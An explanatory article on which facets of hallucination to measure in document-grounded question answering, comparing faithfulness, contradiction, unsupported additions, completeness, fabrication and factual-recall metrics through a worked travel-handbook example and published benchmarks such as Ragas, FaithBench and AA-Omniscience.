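# Which facets of hallucination to evaluate in document-grounded question answering

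## How systems answer from documents, and what can go wrong in an answer

In document-grounded question answering, a system answers a question from documents that a user supplies or the system retrieves, and is told to rely on them. Companies use it so that staff can get answers from policies, contracts and reports without reading them through. A large language model, a program that has learned to continue text from a great deal of example text, writes the answer. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, describes the job as answering accurately from what is in the documents, "and only what is in them".

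A system that answers from documents can contradict them, add claims they do not contain, leave out a rule that matters, invent an answer to a question they do not cover, or cite the wrong passage. People have called each of these errors hallucination. A system may be good at avoiding one and bad at avoiding another, so anyone measuring hallucination has to first decide which errors to count.

### From the question to the answer

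In the simplest arrangement, the user pastes the documents into the prompt with the question. The document text the model receives with the question is called the context. Pasting works as long as everything fits, and Roig tested models on contexts of up to 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

For larger collections some other component has to choose what the model receives. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced under that name. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and computed a vector for each, a list of numbers that stands for its content. A component called the retriever turns the question into a vector too and picks the chunks whose vectors match it best, five or ten of them during training. The generator,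 a language model, then writes an answer from the question and a chunk joined together. In one version of the design the system weighs up the chunks like this:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, and the sum runs over the retrieved chunks z. p(z | x) measures how well a chunk matches the question, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that the generator writes y when given that chunk. An answer that is likely only under a badly matching chunk therefore gets a low overall probability.

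Current systems have more stages than earlier ones and usually put the selected chunks into one prompt. The pipeline in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) follows the pattern common in industry. It splits the documents into chunks, retrieves candidates for the question, reranks them with a separate model, and passes the top few to the generator.

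Each stage before generation can cause a bad answer. Leung and colleagues asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. One chunk explained that it faces the ocean where 60% of the world's typhoons form, but referred to it only as "the country". The retriever gave that chunk a low score, and the system gave a vague answer about location, climate and topography. Another question asked which of two defendants had the longer sentence. The retriever found the chunk with H. Price's eight-year sentence, but the reranker placed it below the cutoff. The system answered, correctly, that the context did not mention Price's sentence, even though the documents did.

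The generator causes other errors. The system included Parkinson's disease in a patient's medical history, although the records described good general health before the present symptoms. It answered that a company had raised nothing in December 2018, when the documents did not cover how much the company raised that month. In response to a question about two defendants' sentences, it gave the sentence for one and said the other had a right of appeal.

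Leung and colleagues ran 3,108 English questions, and a language model marked 832 of the answers wrong. Their automatic classifier attributed 272 of these errors to the generator and the other 560 to chunking, retrieval or reranking. It labelled only 34 as fabricated content, compared with 178 as misreadings of retrieved text. These counts are rough, because the classifier's choice of stage matched the human annotators' only 57.8% of the time. It also attributed errors to the generator more often than the annotators did, so the share that start in earlier stages may be even larger.

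*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates answers that fail because the evidence never reached the model from answers that fail even though the evidence was in the context. The search index or the retriever probably needs repair when evidence is missing, and the prompt or the model when evidence is misused. A single score for right and wrong answers counts both kinds of failure together.

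Some newer systems search more than once. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) calls this agentic RAG: the model writes a search query, receives the results, and then either writes another query or answers. This helps with questions whose second half depends on the answer to the first, but an early mistake can misdirect later searches. An evaluator has to record everything the searches returned, because that is the context for the final answer.

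### What the model brings from training

Besides the context, a model can draw on the many facts that training leaves in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Lewis and colleagues called this store parametric memory. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions, their system was right 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero on those questions. Parametric memory is useful in a general-knowledge quiz, but it is a hazard for an assistant that answers from a company's expense rules, because training has probably taught the model what such rules tend to look like and nothing about this company's.

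The two sources can also disagree, which researchers call a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists this alongside conflicts between retrieved documents and inconsistencies within the model's training knowledge. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, each preceded by one sentence containing a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the conversation already contained the model's own earlier answer, the rates for Claude and GPT-5.5 fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and all five models followed the sentence less often on well-known subjects.

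The instruction also made a large difference. The models almost always followed an instruction to use only the document, but they followed an instruction to use their own knowledge between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. So in document-grounded question answering, where the instruction favours the documents, a mistake in a document will probably appear in the answer. The test sentences were short and blunt, though, and a mistake deep inside a long manual might affect answers differently.

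### Two uses of the word "hallucination"

In everyday use, a hallucination is false information stated as fact. Merriam-Webster defines the computing sense of *hallucination* as "a plausible but false or misleading response". The Cambridge Dictionary added a sense in 2023, in which an AI that hallucinates "produces false information" (University of Cambridge, 2023). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) also uses the word for "plausible but false statements". All three definitions judge a system's statements against facts about the world.

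Much research on documents instead tests whether the source supports the content. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Under this definition, a true statement can be a hallucination if the source does not support it, and a false statement copied correctly from the source is not one.

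Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace how researchers came to use the word "hallucination" in different ways. Researchers in machine translation first used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for passages that the source document did not support. As models became more capable, researchers increasingly applied it to anything fluent and false, with or without a source. Liu and colleagues give an example where these uses conflict. A passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, but when asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on open questions might not, because it is true.

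Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation specify what counts as true, how much of that the model can see, and which source wins in a conflict. This is good advice, but evaluators still have to make those choices. For systems with retrieval, Liu and colleagues count both the document collection and general world knowledge as the reference, and the retrieved documents take precedence. A true statement that appears nowhere in the documents would pass under that rule, but Ji and colleagues would class it as a hallucination.

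Some authors split "hallucination" into separate terms. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026), written by employees of a company that sells such a system, calls a wrong answer a factual hallucination and an answer without support from the documents a grounding violation, even if it is correct. But authors also differ in how they use the replacement terms. Roig's "faithfulness" score, for instance, measures accuracy on single-document questions and on questions about things that the documents do not contain, which is broader than the usual meaning of the term.

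### The travel handbook and the facets

Suppose that a company's travel handbook consists of these sentences:

1. Staff travelling to Geneva, the capital of Switzerland, may claim up to 180 francs a night.
2. Staff must file claims within 30 days of their return.
3. Claims above 1,000 francs need a manager's written approval.

An employee asks, "I spent six nights in Geneva and returned on 4 March. How much can I claim, and by when?" Six nights at 180 francs come to 1,080 francs, and thirty days after 4 March is 3 April. The total is more than 1,000 francs, so the approval rule applies. The full answer is that the employee can claim up to 1,080 francs, by 3 April, with a manager's written approval.

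The employee did not ask about approval but needs to know about it. Sentence 3 does not mention Geneva, nights or a deadline, so if the handbook were a small part of a long manual, a retriever could miss that sentence, just as it missed the typhoon chunk. The handbook also wrongly calls Geneva the Swiss capital, when the Swiss government sits in Bern.

A facet is one property of an answer, or of a system's behaviour, that an evaluator can score separately from the others. For several facets the evaluator first divides the answer into claims, statements that can each stand or fall alone. A judge, who may be a person or may be another model, then decides whether each claim or the whole answer meets the criterion. The facets, and the terms that go with them, are these:

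- *Faithfulness*, which many sources call groundedness: whether the context supports every claim in the answer.
- *Contradiction* (also intrinsic hallucination): a claim that conflicts with the context.
- *Unsupported addition* (also extrinsic hallucination): a claim that the context neither supports nor contradicts, whether true or false.
- *Factual correctness*: whether a claim is true in the world, whatever the context says.
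- *Factual recall*: answering from what the model learned in training, with no documents supplied.
- *Extraction accuracy*: the share of answerable questions for which the answer gives the fact that the documents state.
- *Completeness*: whether the answer contains everything in the documents that the question calls for.
- *Fabrication rate*: the share of questions with no answer in the documents to which the system gives a specific answer anyway.
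- *Abstention*: declining to answer, or saying that the documents do not contain the answer.
- *Parametric leakage*: an answer that comes from the model's training and not from the documents, even if it is true.
- *Citation support*: whether the passage cited for a claim supports that claim.

The table gives one faulty answer for each kind of failure. Every answer except the Zurich one responds to the employee's question. "Full answer" stands for the correct reply above.

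| Answer | What is wrong | Facet it tests |
|---|---|---|
| "You can claim up to 200 francs a night, so 1,200 francs." | The handbook's limit is 180 | Faithfulness (contradiction) |
| Full answer, plus "Geneva is in the French-speaking part of Switzerland." | True, but not in the handbook | Faithfulness (unsupported addition) |
| Full answer, plus "Geneva is Switzerland's largest city." | Not in the handbook, and false: Zurich is larger | Faithfulness (unsupported addition) and factual correctness |
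| "Up to 1,080 francs, by 3 April." | The approval rule is missing | Completeness |
| Asked for the nightly limit in Zurich: "160 francs." | The handbook has no limit for Zurich | Fabrication rate |
| Full answer, with sentence 3 cited for the deadline | The deadline is in sentence 2 | Citation support |
| Full answer, plus "Geneva is the capital of Switzerland." | Faithful to the handbook, but false | Factual correctness |

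The 200-franc answer would also lose the system a point for extraction accuracy, because it misstates a figure given in the handbook. For Zurich, the system should abstain and tell the employee that the handbook gives no limit. The invented 160 francs might come from another employer's policy in the training data, which would make it parametric leakage, or from no particular source, and the answer would be worded the same in either case.

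## Faithfulness: whether the documents support each claim

To judge faithfulness, an evaluator splits the answer into claims and checks whether the context supports each one. If any claim is unsupported, the answer is unfaithful. The evaluator doesn't consider whether the claims are true or where the model got them. For example, if an answer gives 160 francs for Zurich and the handbook doesn't contain that figure, the answer is unfaithful regardless of where the model got it.

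Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write this test as a formula. With C for the context, it becomes:

unfaithful(a, C) = 1 if there is a claim c in claims(a) such that C ⊭ c; otherwise 0

Here a is the answer and claims(a) is the set of claims it makes. C ⊨ c means the context gives sufficient evidence for claim c, and ⊭ means it does not. Valjakka and colleagues wrote the formula for quiz questions, so their version uses a short list of reference answers instead of the context. They also call claims(a) an idealisation. Real answers are not written as lists of claims, so somebody has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins.

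The full answer to the employee makes three claims, about the total, the deadline and the approval. The handbook supports all three, so the formula gives 0. Adding "Geneva is in the French-speaking part of Switzerland" changes the result to 1, and ten more sentences like it would leave it at 1.

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) automates the test. A language model rewrites each sentence of the answer as one or more short statements, then judges, yes or no, whether the context supports each one. The score is F = |V| / |S|, where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number judged to be supported. The travel answer with the extra sentence about Geneva scores 3/4, or 0.75. The other method counts the same answer as simply unfaithful, yet people call both results faithfulness.

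### Unsupported claims and contradicted claims

Some unsupported claims contradict the context (C ⊨ ¬c), and others add information that it neither supports nor rules out. An evaluator who counts only contradictions will catch "200 francs a night" but miss the sentence about the language people speak in Geneva.

Documents in the context can also contradict each other. Suppose a search returns last year's handbook, which sets a limit of 170 francs, and this year's, which sets a different one. An answer that gives the old limit still counts as faithful, because one of the documents supports it. The formula doesn't include document dates, so the evaluator has to add a rule to favour the newer document.

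The terms intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination come from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Their annotators marked unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and sorted them by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. For example, one system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" about an article that named Khan only as a candidate's likely rival. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the document, as when another system changed Zac Goldsmith's first name to "Nigel".

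Ji and colleagues later used "intrinsic" for claims that the source contradicts and "extrinsic" for claims that it neither supports nor contradicts, as in the list of facets. Their scheme usually agrees with that of Maynez and colleagues, but not always. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the US president without making clear that Obama holds it. They classify "President Obama" in a summary of that article as intrinsic because it combines material from the article. Under Ji and colleagues' definitions it would be extrinsic, because the article does not contradict it. The schemes would also disagree about "Staff need a manager's approval to travel to Geneva", which recombines words from the handbook into a rule that the handbook neither contains nor rules out. Valjakka and colleagues treat contradiction as the typical intrinsic case and credit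 the scheme to both works, which obscures this difference.

In the experiment by Maynez and colleagues, 17% to 20% of each system's summaries contained an intrinsic hallucination, and 63% to 72% contained an extrinsic one. These rates are weak evidence about current systems, because the models were small by present standards and had learned from summaries in which journalists added outside facts (73% of the journalists' own summaries had extrinsic content). The experiment does show that the two kinds of error can occur at very different rates in the same texts, which matters because many published measures count only one of them.

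*MedRAGChecker* (2026), a checker for biomedical answers, and *MRAG-Suite* (2025), which covers systems that retrieve images as well as text, both define faithfulness as the share of claims that the evidence supports. They define "hallucination rate" differently: in MedRAGChecker it is the share of claims that the evidence contradicts, while in MRAG-Suite it is the share that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

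The software toolkit DeepEval also has a faithfulness score. According to its documentation page *Faithfulness*, a claim passes by default if it does not contradict the retrieved text. According to an FAQ answer on the same page, a true claim missing from the retrieved text counts as unfaithful, but this appears to hold only if the user turns on an option to penalise ambiguous claims.

Suppose that an answer makes ten claims, of which the context supports seven, contradicts one and is silent on two. The published rules give these results:

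| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Formula above | Any unsupported claim | Unfaithful |
| Ragas faithfulness | Supported claims | 70% |
| DeepEval faithfulness, default | Claims without a contradiction | 90% |
| MedRAGChecker hallucination rate | Contradicted claims | 10% |
| MRAG-Suite hallucination rate | Claims on which the context is silent | 20% |

An experiment with DeepEval shows how badly the "no contradiction" rule can mislead. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 250 biomedical questions through five retrieval methods and once more with no documents. Average faithfulness scores ranged from 0.893 to 0.902 with documents and rose to 0.978 without them. Bal and Puhan explain that an answer cannot contradict an empty context. Their prompt also told the model to report insufficient evidence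 when the documents fell short, so some of the answers without documents may have been refusals, which contain little that could contradict a context.

### Attribution to identified sources

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) treat a statement s as supported by, or "attributable to", a source P if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". They call the full standard Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS).

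AIS is stricter than the formula. The system has to supply P, the particular passages that support the statement, so support elsewhere in the collection does not count. The statement also has to be clear to a reader who knows the conversation and the date. "He was 25 years old" is unclear on its own, but after a question about George Harrison's first solo album, it means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The annotator checks that longer sentence against the source. Similarly, "By 3 April" is clear to the employee when read with the question.

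Annotators first read the answer without the source and decide whether they understand it, because people who can see the source tend to forgive vague wording. They then read the source and decide whether it supports all the information in the answer. Misleading wording, missing important context and small changes in detail all count as failures.

Rashkin and colleagues tested whether the standard detects answers written without evidence by comparing versions of a language model that they had trained on conversational questions. Annotators found 87–88% of the understandable answers attributable when the model was given the relevant passage, and 22–25% when it was not. A faithfulness measure should give lower scores when the model lacks the evidence, but the opposite happened in Bal and Puhan's experiment.

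This strict standard can reject correct answers. One human-written reference answer correctly named *Carousel* as the musical containing "You'll Never Walk Alone" and dated it to 1945, but it failed because the passage did not give the year. Two of the researchers, acting as expert judges, also rejected an answer about John Mayer's charity that the annotators had accepted. The passage's sentence about the charity gave only his surname, and Rashkin and colleagues suggest that such differences in naming may leave doubt about whether the passage refers to the same person. Someone evaluating answers drawn from company documents would probably want a more relaxed rule for names, since a handbook rarely repeats a department's full title in every section.

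### Hard cases in the handbook

The number 1,080 does not appear in the handbook. Maynez and colleagues do not count a claim as a hallucination if a reader can infer it from the document, and Rashkin and colleagues allow arithmetic, so 6 × 180 = 1,080 counts as supported. But the six comes from the employee's question, so the evaluator has to accept the facts in the question as premises, or the correct total will look unsupported.

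This can go wrong in the procedure that Es and colleagues published, because the model is given the question when it splits the answer into statements, but only the context and the statements when it checks them. The handbook is enough to confirm the statement "For six nights in Geneva, the limit is 1,080 francs". But a careful checker should reject "You can claim up to 1,080 francs", because the number of nights is missing.

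Checking the deadline takes more background knowledge. To get from 4 March to 3 April, the reader must know that March has 31 days and start counting on the day after the return. Counting the day of return as day one gives 2 April. The usual reading supports 3 April, and an evaluator should write down the counting rule before judging starts. An answer of 13 April is a contradiction on either reading.

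Inference of this kind is common in real answers. For *MEMERAG*, Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025) had native speakers label 2,322 sentences from answers in five languages, where each answer was written from five Wikipedia passages. The annotators judged 65.2% of the English sentences to be supported, made up of 8.5% direct paraphrases, 41.2% logical conclusions and 15.5% "other". Excluding logical conclusions would have cut the supported share to 24.0%. The annotators also classed 10.0% of the English sentences as wrong reasoning, compared with at most 1.9% in any other language. Each language had its own annotators, so part of that gap may come from differences in how they applied the labels.

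Common knowledge is harder to judge because an answer can use it in different ways. Almost nobody would object to an answer that uses the length of March to reach a conclusion about the handbook. But a sentence such as "The franc is the Swiss currency" states common knowledge as a separate claim, and it fails under the formula because the handbook does not contain it.

The scoring instructions in *WinSyn* (2026), an automatic pipeline for testing company question answering, take the opposite approach. The judge marks common knowledge and trivially true statements as supported, and gives half credit for claims that the evidence only partly confirms. This avoids penalizing harmless remarks, but it also means the judge should mark "Bern is the capital of Switzerland" as supported by the handbook that mistakenly names Geneva, because the claim is common knowledge. An exception for common knowledge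 should apply only when the context does not contradict the claim.

Paraphrase can also make it hard to judge whether a claim is supported. The handbook allows staff to claim "up to 180 francs a night". If an answer shortens this to "You can claim 180 francs a night", an employee who paid 150 might ask for 180. Another reader would take the sentence to mean the same as the original. Rashkin and colleagues would fail it if the annotator thought the wording misleading. Cruz Blandón and colleagues label this "nuance shift" and count it as unsupported. The label applied to 6.8% of the English sentences and 0.6% of the German ones. "You will receive 180 francs a night" is more clearly unsupported, because the handbook promises no fixed payment.

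Suppose finally that the answer adds, "That is a generous limit." A strict judge would fail this sentence because the handbook doesn't say it. But an evaluator could reasonably leave it off the list of claims, since documents don't usually confirm or refute statements of this sort. Valjakka and colleagues use a separate formula for factual correctness that checks the truth only of specific claims such as dates, names and numbers, and the same filter would work here. The filter should still keep opinions that the answer attributes to the document, because those can be checked. For example, "The handbook describes the limit as generous" is false because the handbook contains no such description.

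### FaithBench and its labels for borderline cases

A yes-or-no verdict forces a choice on every one of these cases. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries by ten language models with human labels, has separate categories for them. Annotators selected any stretch of a summary that the source passage did not support, linked it to the relevant part of the passage, and gave it one or more labels. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describe the labels:

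- *Unwanted*: the content contradicts the passage or has no support.
- *Benign*: the content is missing from the passage, but world knowledge supports it.
- *Questionable*: the annotator could not clearly classify it.

In the travel example, the 200-franc limit would count as unwanted and the sentence about French-speaking Switzerland as benign. The answer without "up to" would probably count as questionable.

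The collection has 75 short passages (median length 184 words), each with ten summaries. The researchers chose passages on which automatic detectors had often disagreed, from a pool that included some texts people had written to trick models into hallucinating. The error rates are therefore much higher than they would be for ordinary documents.

Tamber and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators had chosen. By their counts, 396 of the 750 summaries were unwanted, 67 questionable, 84 benign and 203 free of hallucination. The hallucination rate then depends on which labels count:

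| Labels that count as hallucination | Summaries | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted only | 396 | 52.8% |
| Unwanted and questionable | 463 | 61.7% |
| Unwanted, questionable and benign | 547 | 72.9% |

The rate varies by 20 percentage points across the rows, even though the summaries are the same in each. The original FaithBench evaluation counted unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated, using the worst label any annotator gave. When Tamber and colleagues tested detectors, they left out the benign and questionable summaries, a fifth of the collection. This makes the test labels cleaner, but detectors in actual use will also have to handle ambiguous cases.

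Tamber and colleagues' automatic judge was poor at identifying benign content. It sorted summaries into consistent, benign and unwanted, with access to the human labels for other summaries of the same passage. Of the 84 benign summaries, it labelled only 10 correctly, calling 51 consistent and 23 unwanted.

Cruz Blandón and colleagues had far fewer doubtful cases. Their annotators followed a flow chart and found only 0.2% to 3.2% of sentences too hard to decide, depending on the language. Some of the difference is because the questions were more ordinary than FaithBench's passages. The rules probably explain some of it too. Annotators had to ignore their own knowledge and count new information as unsupported whether or not it was true, so they never had to decide if an addition was harmless.

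### Whether harmless additions should count

Maynez and colleagues argue that outside knowledge is acceptable when it makes a summary better and the result is factual. A sports report is more engaging if the writer understands the game, and a summary for a particular audience may need background that the document leaves out. Ji and colleagues also note that such additions can make a text more informative, and that people tolerate them more readily in conversation than in summaries. For example, someone new to Geneva might find it useful to learn that people there speak French, even if the document doesn't mention it.

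Valjakka and colleagues also object that, in quizzes with short reference answers, a strict faithfulness rule penalises a model for adding a correct detail to a correct answer. They limit this objection to quizzes meant to measure truth, and accept that faithfulness is often the right target when a system answers from documents.

Ji and colleagues argue against tolerating additions because readers cannot verify them from the source, which makes even true ones risky. Maynez and colleagues argue for tolerating true additions, but more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were wrong, which weakens their case. Models have since learned far more about the world, so the share is probably much lower today. But readers still cannot tell a true addition from a false one without looking elsewhere, and answering from documents is meant to save them that work.

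General knowledge can support an added remark about Geneva, but not one about a company's own rules. "You should attach your hotel receipt" is sensible advice at most employers, but this one may want a card statement or nothing at all. The additions that would do the most damage in a travel assistant are therefore ones that general knowledge cannot show to be harmless.

The case for counting every addition as unfaithful is stronger in document-grounded question answering, because the user has told the system to rely on the documents and an addition breaks that instruction even if it is true. The strict count is also easier to apply, since the judge needs only the documents. An evaluator who thinks contradictions matter more than harmless additions can report contradictions and additions separately, without deciding which additions are harmless.

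### How the length of an answer changes its score

When one bad claim makes an answer unfaithful, longer answers fail more often. If each claim has an independent probability p of being unsupported, an answer with n claims fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, an answer with three claims has a 5.9% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.98³), and an answer with ten claims has an 18.3% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Es and colleagues score the share of claims that are supported, so both kinds of answer would average 98%, because the error rate per claim is the same.

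Counting an answer as failed if any of its claims is wrong can rank models in the wrong order for someone who wants to know which is more careful. A terse model that makes three claims per answer and gets 2% of them wrong fails on 5.9% of answers. A wordy model that makes ten claims per answer and gets 1% of them wrong fails on 9.6%, even though its error rate per claim is half as high. It would need a per-claim error rate of 0.6% to match the terse model's failure rate.

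Small differences in answer length can matter when errors are common. In the data from Cruz Blandón and colleagues, English answers average 1.6 sentences and Spanish answers 2.25. Annotators found nearly the same share of sentences unsupported in both languages, 31.5% in English and 32.9% in Spanish. If every answer had the average length and errors were independent, about 45% of the English answers and 59% of the Spanish ones would contain an unsupported sentence.

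Real errors are not independent. A model that misreads the nightly limit will also get the total wrong, which may lead it to get the approval rule wrong too. When errors cluster like this, long answers fail less often than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where either all the claims in an answer are wrong or none are, 2% of answers fail at any length. Later claims may also be riskier than earlier ones if the model has already used what the documents offer, and that would make long answers fail more often than the formula predicts. Counting the failures at each length is therefore better than correcting for length with the formula.

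The failure rate for whole answers is still useful because it measures how often users receive an answer containing an error. The wordy model exposes users to more errors for no benefit if its seven extra claims are padding. But if those claims include the approval rule, the terse model has avoided errors by omitting information the employee needed, which only a measure of completeness will detect.

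A score based on the share of supported claims has the opposite weakness, since padding raises it. An answer with one wrong claim in three scores 67%. If the model adds seven accurate quotations from elsewhere in the document, the score rises to 90% even though the wrong claim remains. Maynez and colleagues similarly warned that a system can satisfy automatic checks for support by copying the document's first sentence.

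### Claims, sentences, spans and whole answers

The unit of scoring matters even for a single answer. Suppose the system tells the employee: "You can claim up to 1,080 francs. You must file by 13 April, and you need a manager's written approval." Only the date is wrong.

| Unit | What the judge finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One of three claims fails | 67% |
| Sentence | One of two sentences fails | 50% |
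| Marked span | "13 April", two of twenty words | 90% of words unmarked |
| Whole answer | The answer fails | 0% |

Scoring by claim separates the wrong deadline from the correct approval rule in the same sentence, but the score depends on how the sentence is split. Dividing "a manager's written approval" into one claim about who approves and another about the form would raise the score to 75%. Es and colleagues found some evidence that splitting helps an automatic judge. Their claim-based score agreed with people 95% of the time about which of two answers was more faithful to a Wikipedia page, compared with 72% for a single mark out of ten from the same kind of model. The task was fairly easy, since a model had written one answer in each pair without seeing the page.

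Tamber and colleagues compared claim-level and whole-summary checking on harder material, four collections of labelled summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing gives 50%. AlignScore-large, a small specialised detector, reached 65.2% when it checked claims one at a time and 58.3% when it checked whole summaries. GPT-4o did better on whole summaries, with 76.6% and 77.4% under two different prompts, than on lists of claims, with 73.0%. Splitting summaries into claims seems to help weak judges most, but the GPT-4o result is only suggestive because the claim and whole-summary prompts also differed in other ways.

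Sentences are cheaper for people to label than single facts. Cruz Blandón and colleagues would ideally have judged single facts, but they note that annotators usually judge sentences or whole documents because of cost. Even so, their English annotation took about five and a half minutes per question. The drawback of labelling sentences is that a long sentence with one wrong detail counts the same as a sentence that is wrong throughout.

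Marked spans, which FaithBench and Maynez and colleagues used, show a developer which words to fix. They suit additions and wrong figures better than omissions. When an answer drops "up to", for example, annotators have no wrong word to select and must mark something nearby. Annotators also rarely select exactly the same words, so researchers need a rule for combining their marks. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common, which gives a lower hallucination rate than FaithBench's worst-label rule would.

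Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole outputs, because statements that are each correct can mislead when read together. Suppose the assistant replies, "Claims above 1,000 francs need a manager's approval. Your limit is 180 francs a night." The handbook supports both sentences, so a judge who checks claims one at a time would pass them. But an employee who reads both could easily conclude that no approval is needed.

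## Truth in the world: how faithfulness differs from factual recall

A claim can be faithful to the documents and also true, or it can be only one of these, or neither. The travel handbook gives an example of each combination:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "The limit in Geneva is 180 francs a night." | "Geneva is the capital of Switzerland." |
| Unfaithful | "Geneva is in the French-speaking part of Switzerland." | "Geneva is Switzerland's largest city." |

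"Bern is the capital of Switzerland" would also go in the lower left cell. It is true, but it contradicts the handbook.

The company decides what it will pay for a hotel, so putting 180 francs in the handbook makes that the limit, and a faithful answer about the limit is true while the handbook is in force. But the company does not decide which city is the Swiss capital, and the handbook names the wrong one, so a faithful answer about the capital is false. Policies and contracts mostly create the rules they state. News articles, medical records and research reports mostly describe things that would be the same if nobody had written them down, so a faithful answer drawn from them can more easily be false.

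*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a test of 827 questions in Arabic, calls the two kinds of error factual hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. The sentence about Geneva's size would be both.

### What evidence each check needs

Factual correctness has a formula much like the one for faithfulness. With W for the facts of the world, it is:

incorrect(a, W) = 1 if there is a claim c in claims(a) such that W ⊨ ¬c; otherwise 0

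W ⊨ ¬c means that the facts make claim c false. The formula does not include the context C, so its result does not depend on which documents the model received. Every definite claim is either true or false in the world, even when the context neither supports nor contradicts it.

In practice, no evaluator has W. They have an encyclopedia, a search engine or an expert, which also leave some claims unsettled. Suppose the assistant adds, "The hotel opposite the station has 84 rooms", and the evaluator can't find a room count anywhere. The claim would pass if the evaluator fails only refuted claims, but not if every claim must be confirmed. Alansari and Luqman's definitions contain both rules. They describe hallucination in general as output not grounded in verified facts, and factual hallucination as information that contradicts verifiable knowledge.

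To judge faithfulness, an evaluator needs the context, the question, and ordinary language and arithmetic skills. Another evaluator can repeat the check years later from the stored text. To judge truth, the evaluator also needs outside sources and a date, because "The limit is 180 francs" becomes false the day the company changes the limit.

For private documents, there may be no outside source to check an answer against. The handbook is the only evidence of the company's hotel limit, so checking whether an answer about the limit is true means checking that the answer is faithful to the handbook and that the handbook is current.

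### Testing recall without documents

Researchers test factual recall by asking a model short questions, without giving it documents or a search tool, and comparing its answers with reference answers. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5% on one such test, SimpleQA Verified, and that its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 72.1%.

FACTS Parametric is another, with 2,104 questions such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. To build it, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025) started from questions that reflect the interests of many users and kept those with a short, stable answer that Wikipedia confirms, since most models have probably trained on Wikipedia. They then discarded every question that any of five models that anyone can download got right. Three people checked each remaining question.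 Because the filter deliberately makes the test hard, a score of 60% does not mean that a model gets 40% of ordinary questions wrong.

Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference answers with search, and also grades the test. This might favour Google's models, although Cheng and colleagues found the same ranking with a mixed panel of graders.

The main score is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so declining to answer counts the same as a wrong answer. GPT-5 mini and o4 mini had similar scores, 16.0% and 20.4%, but different error rates. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions and got about 16% wrong, while o4 mini declined only 10.5% and got about 69% wrong.

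*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, was designed to tell these two kinds of model apart. A program wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The model gets no context or tools, and the prompt instructs it to answer only if it is confident, since declining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted.

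In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy, adds new ones and corrects faulty ones. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and still allows no tools.

### The denominator of AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate

The best-known number from AA-Omniscience is its "hallucination rate":

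hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Here i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones, and a the number of questions the model declined. The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page with the current results, defines the rate the same way.

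Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, the setting that lets a model reason longest. The same article ranks Astra second in accuracy, so a model can recall many facts and still often guess when it lacks the answer.

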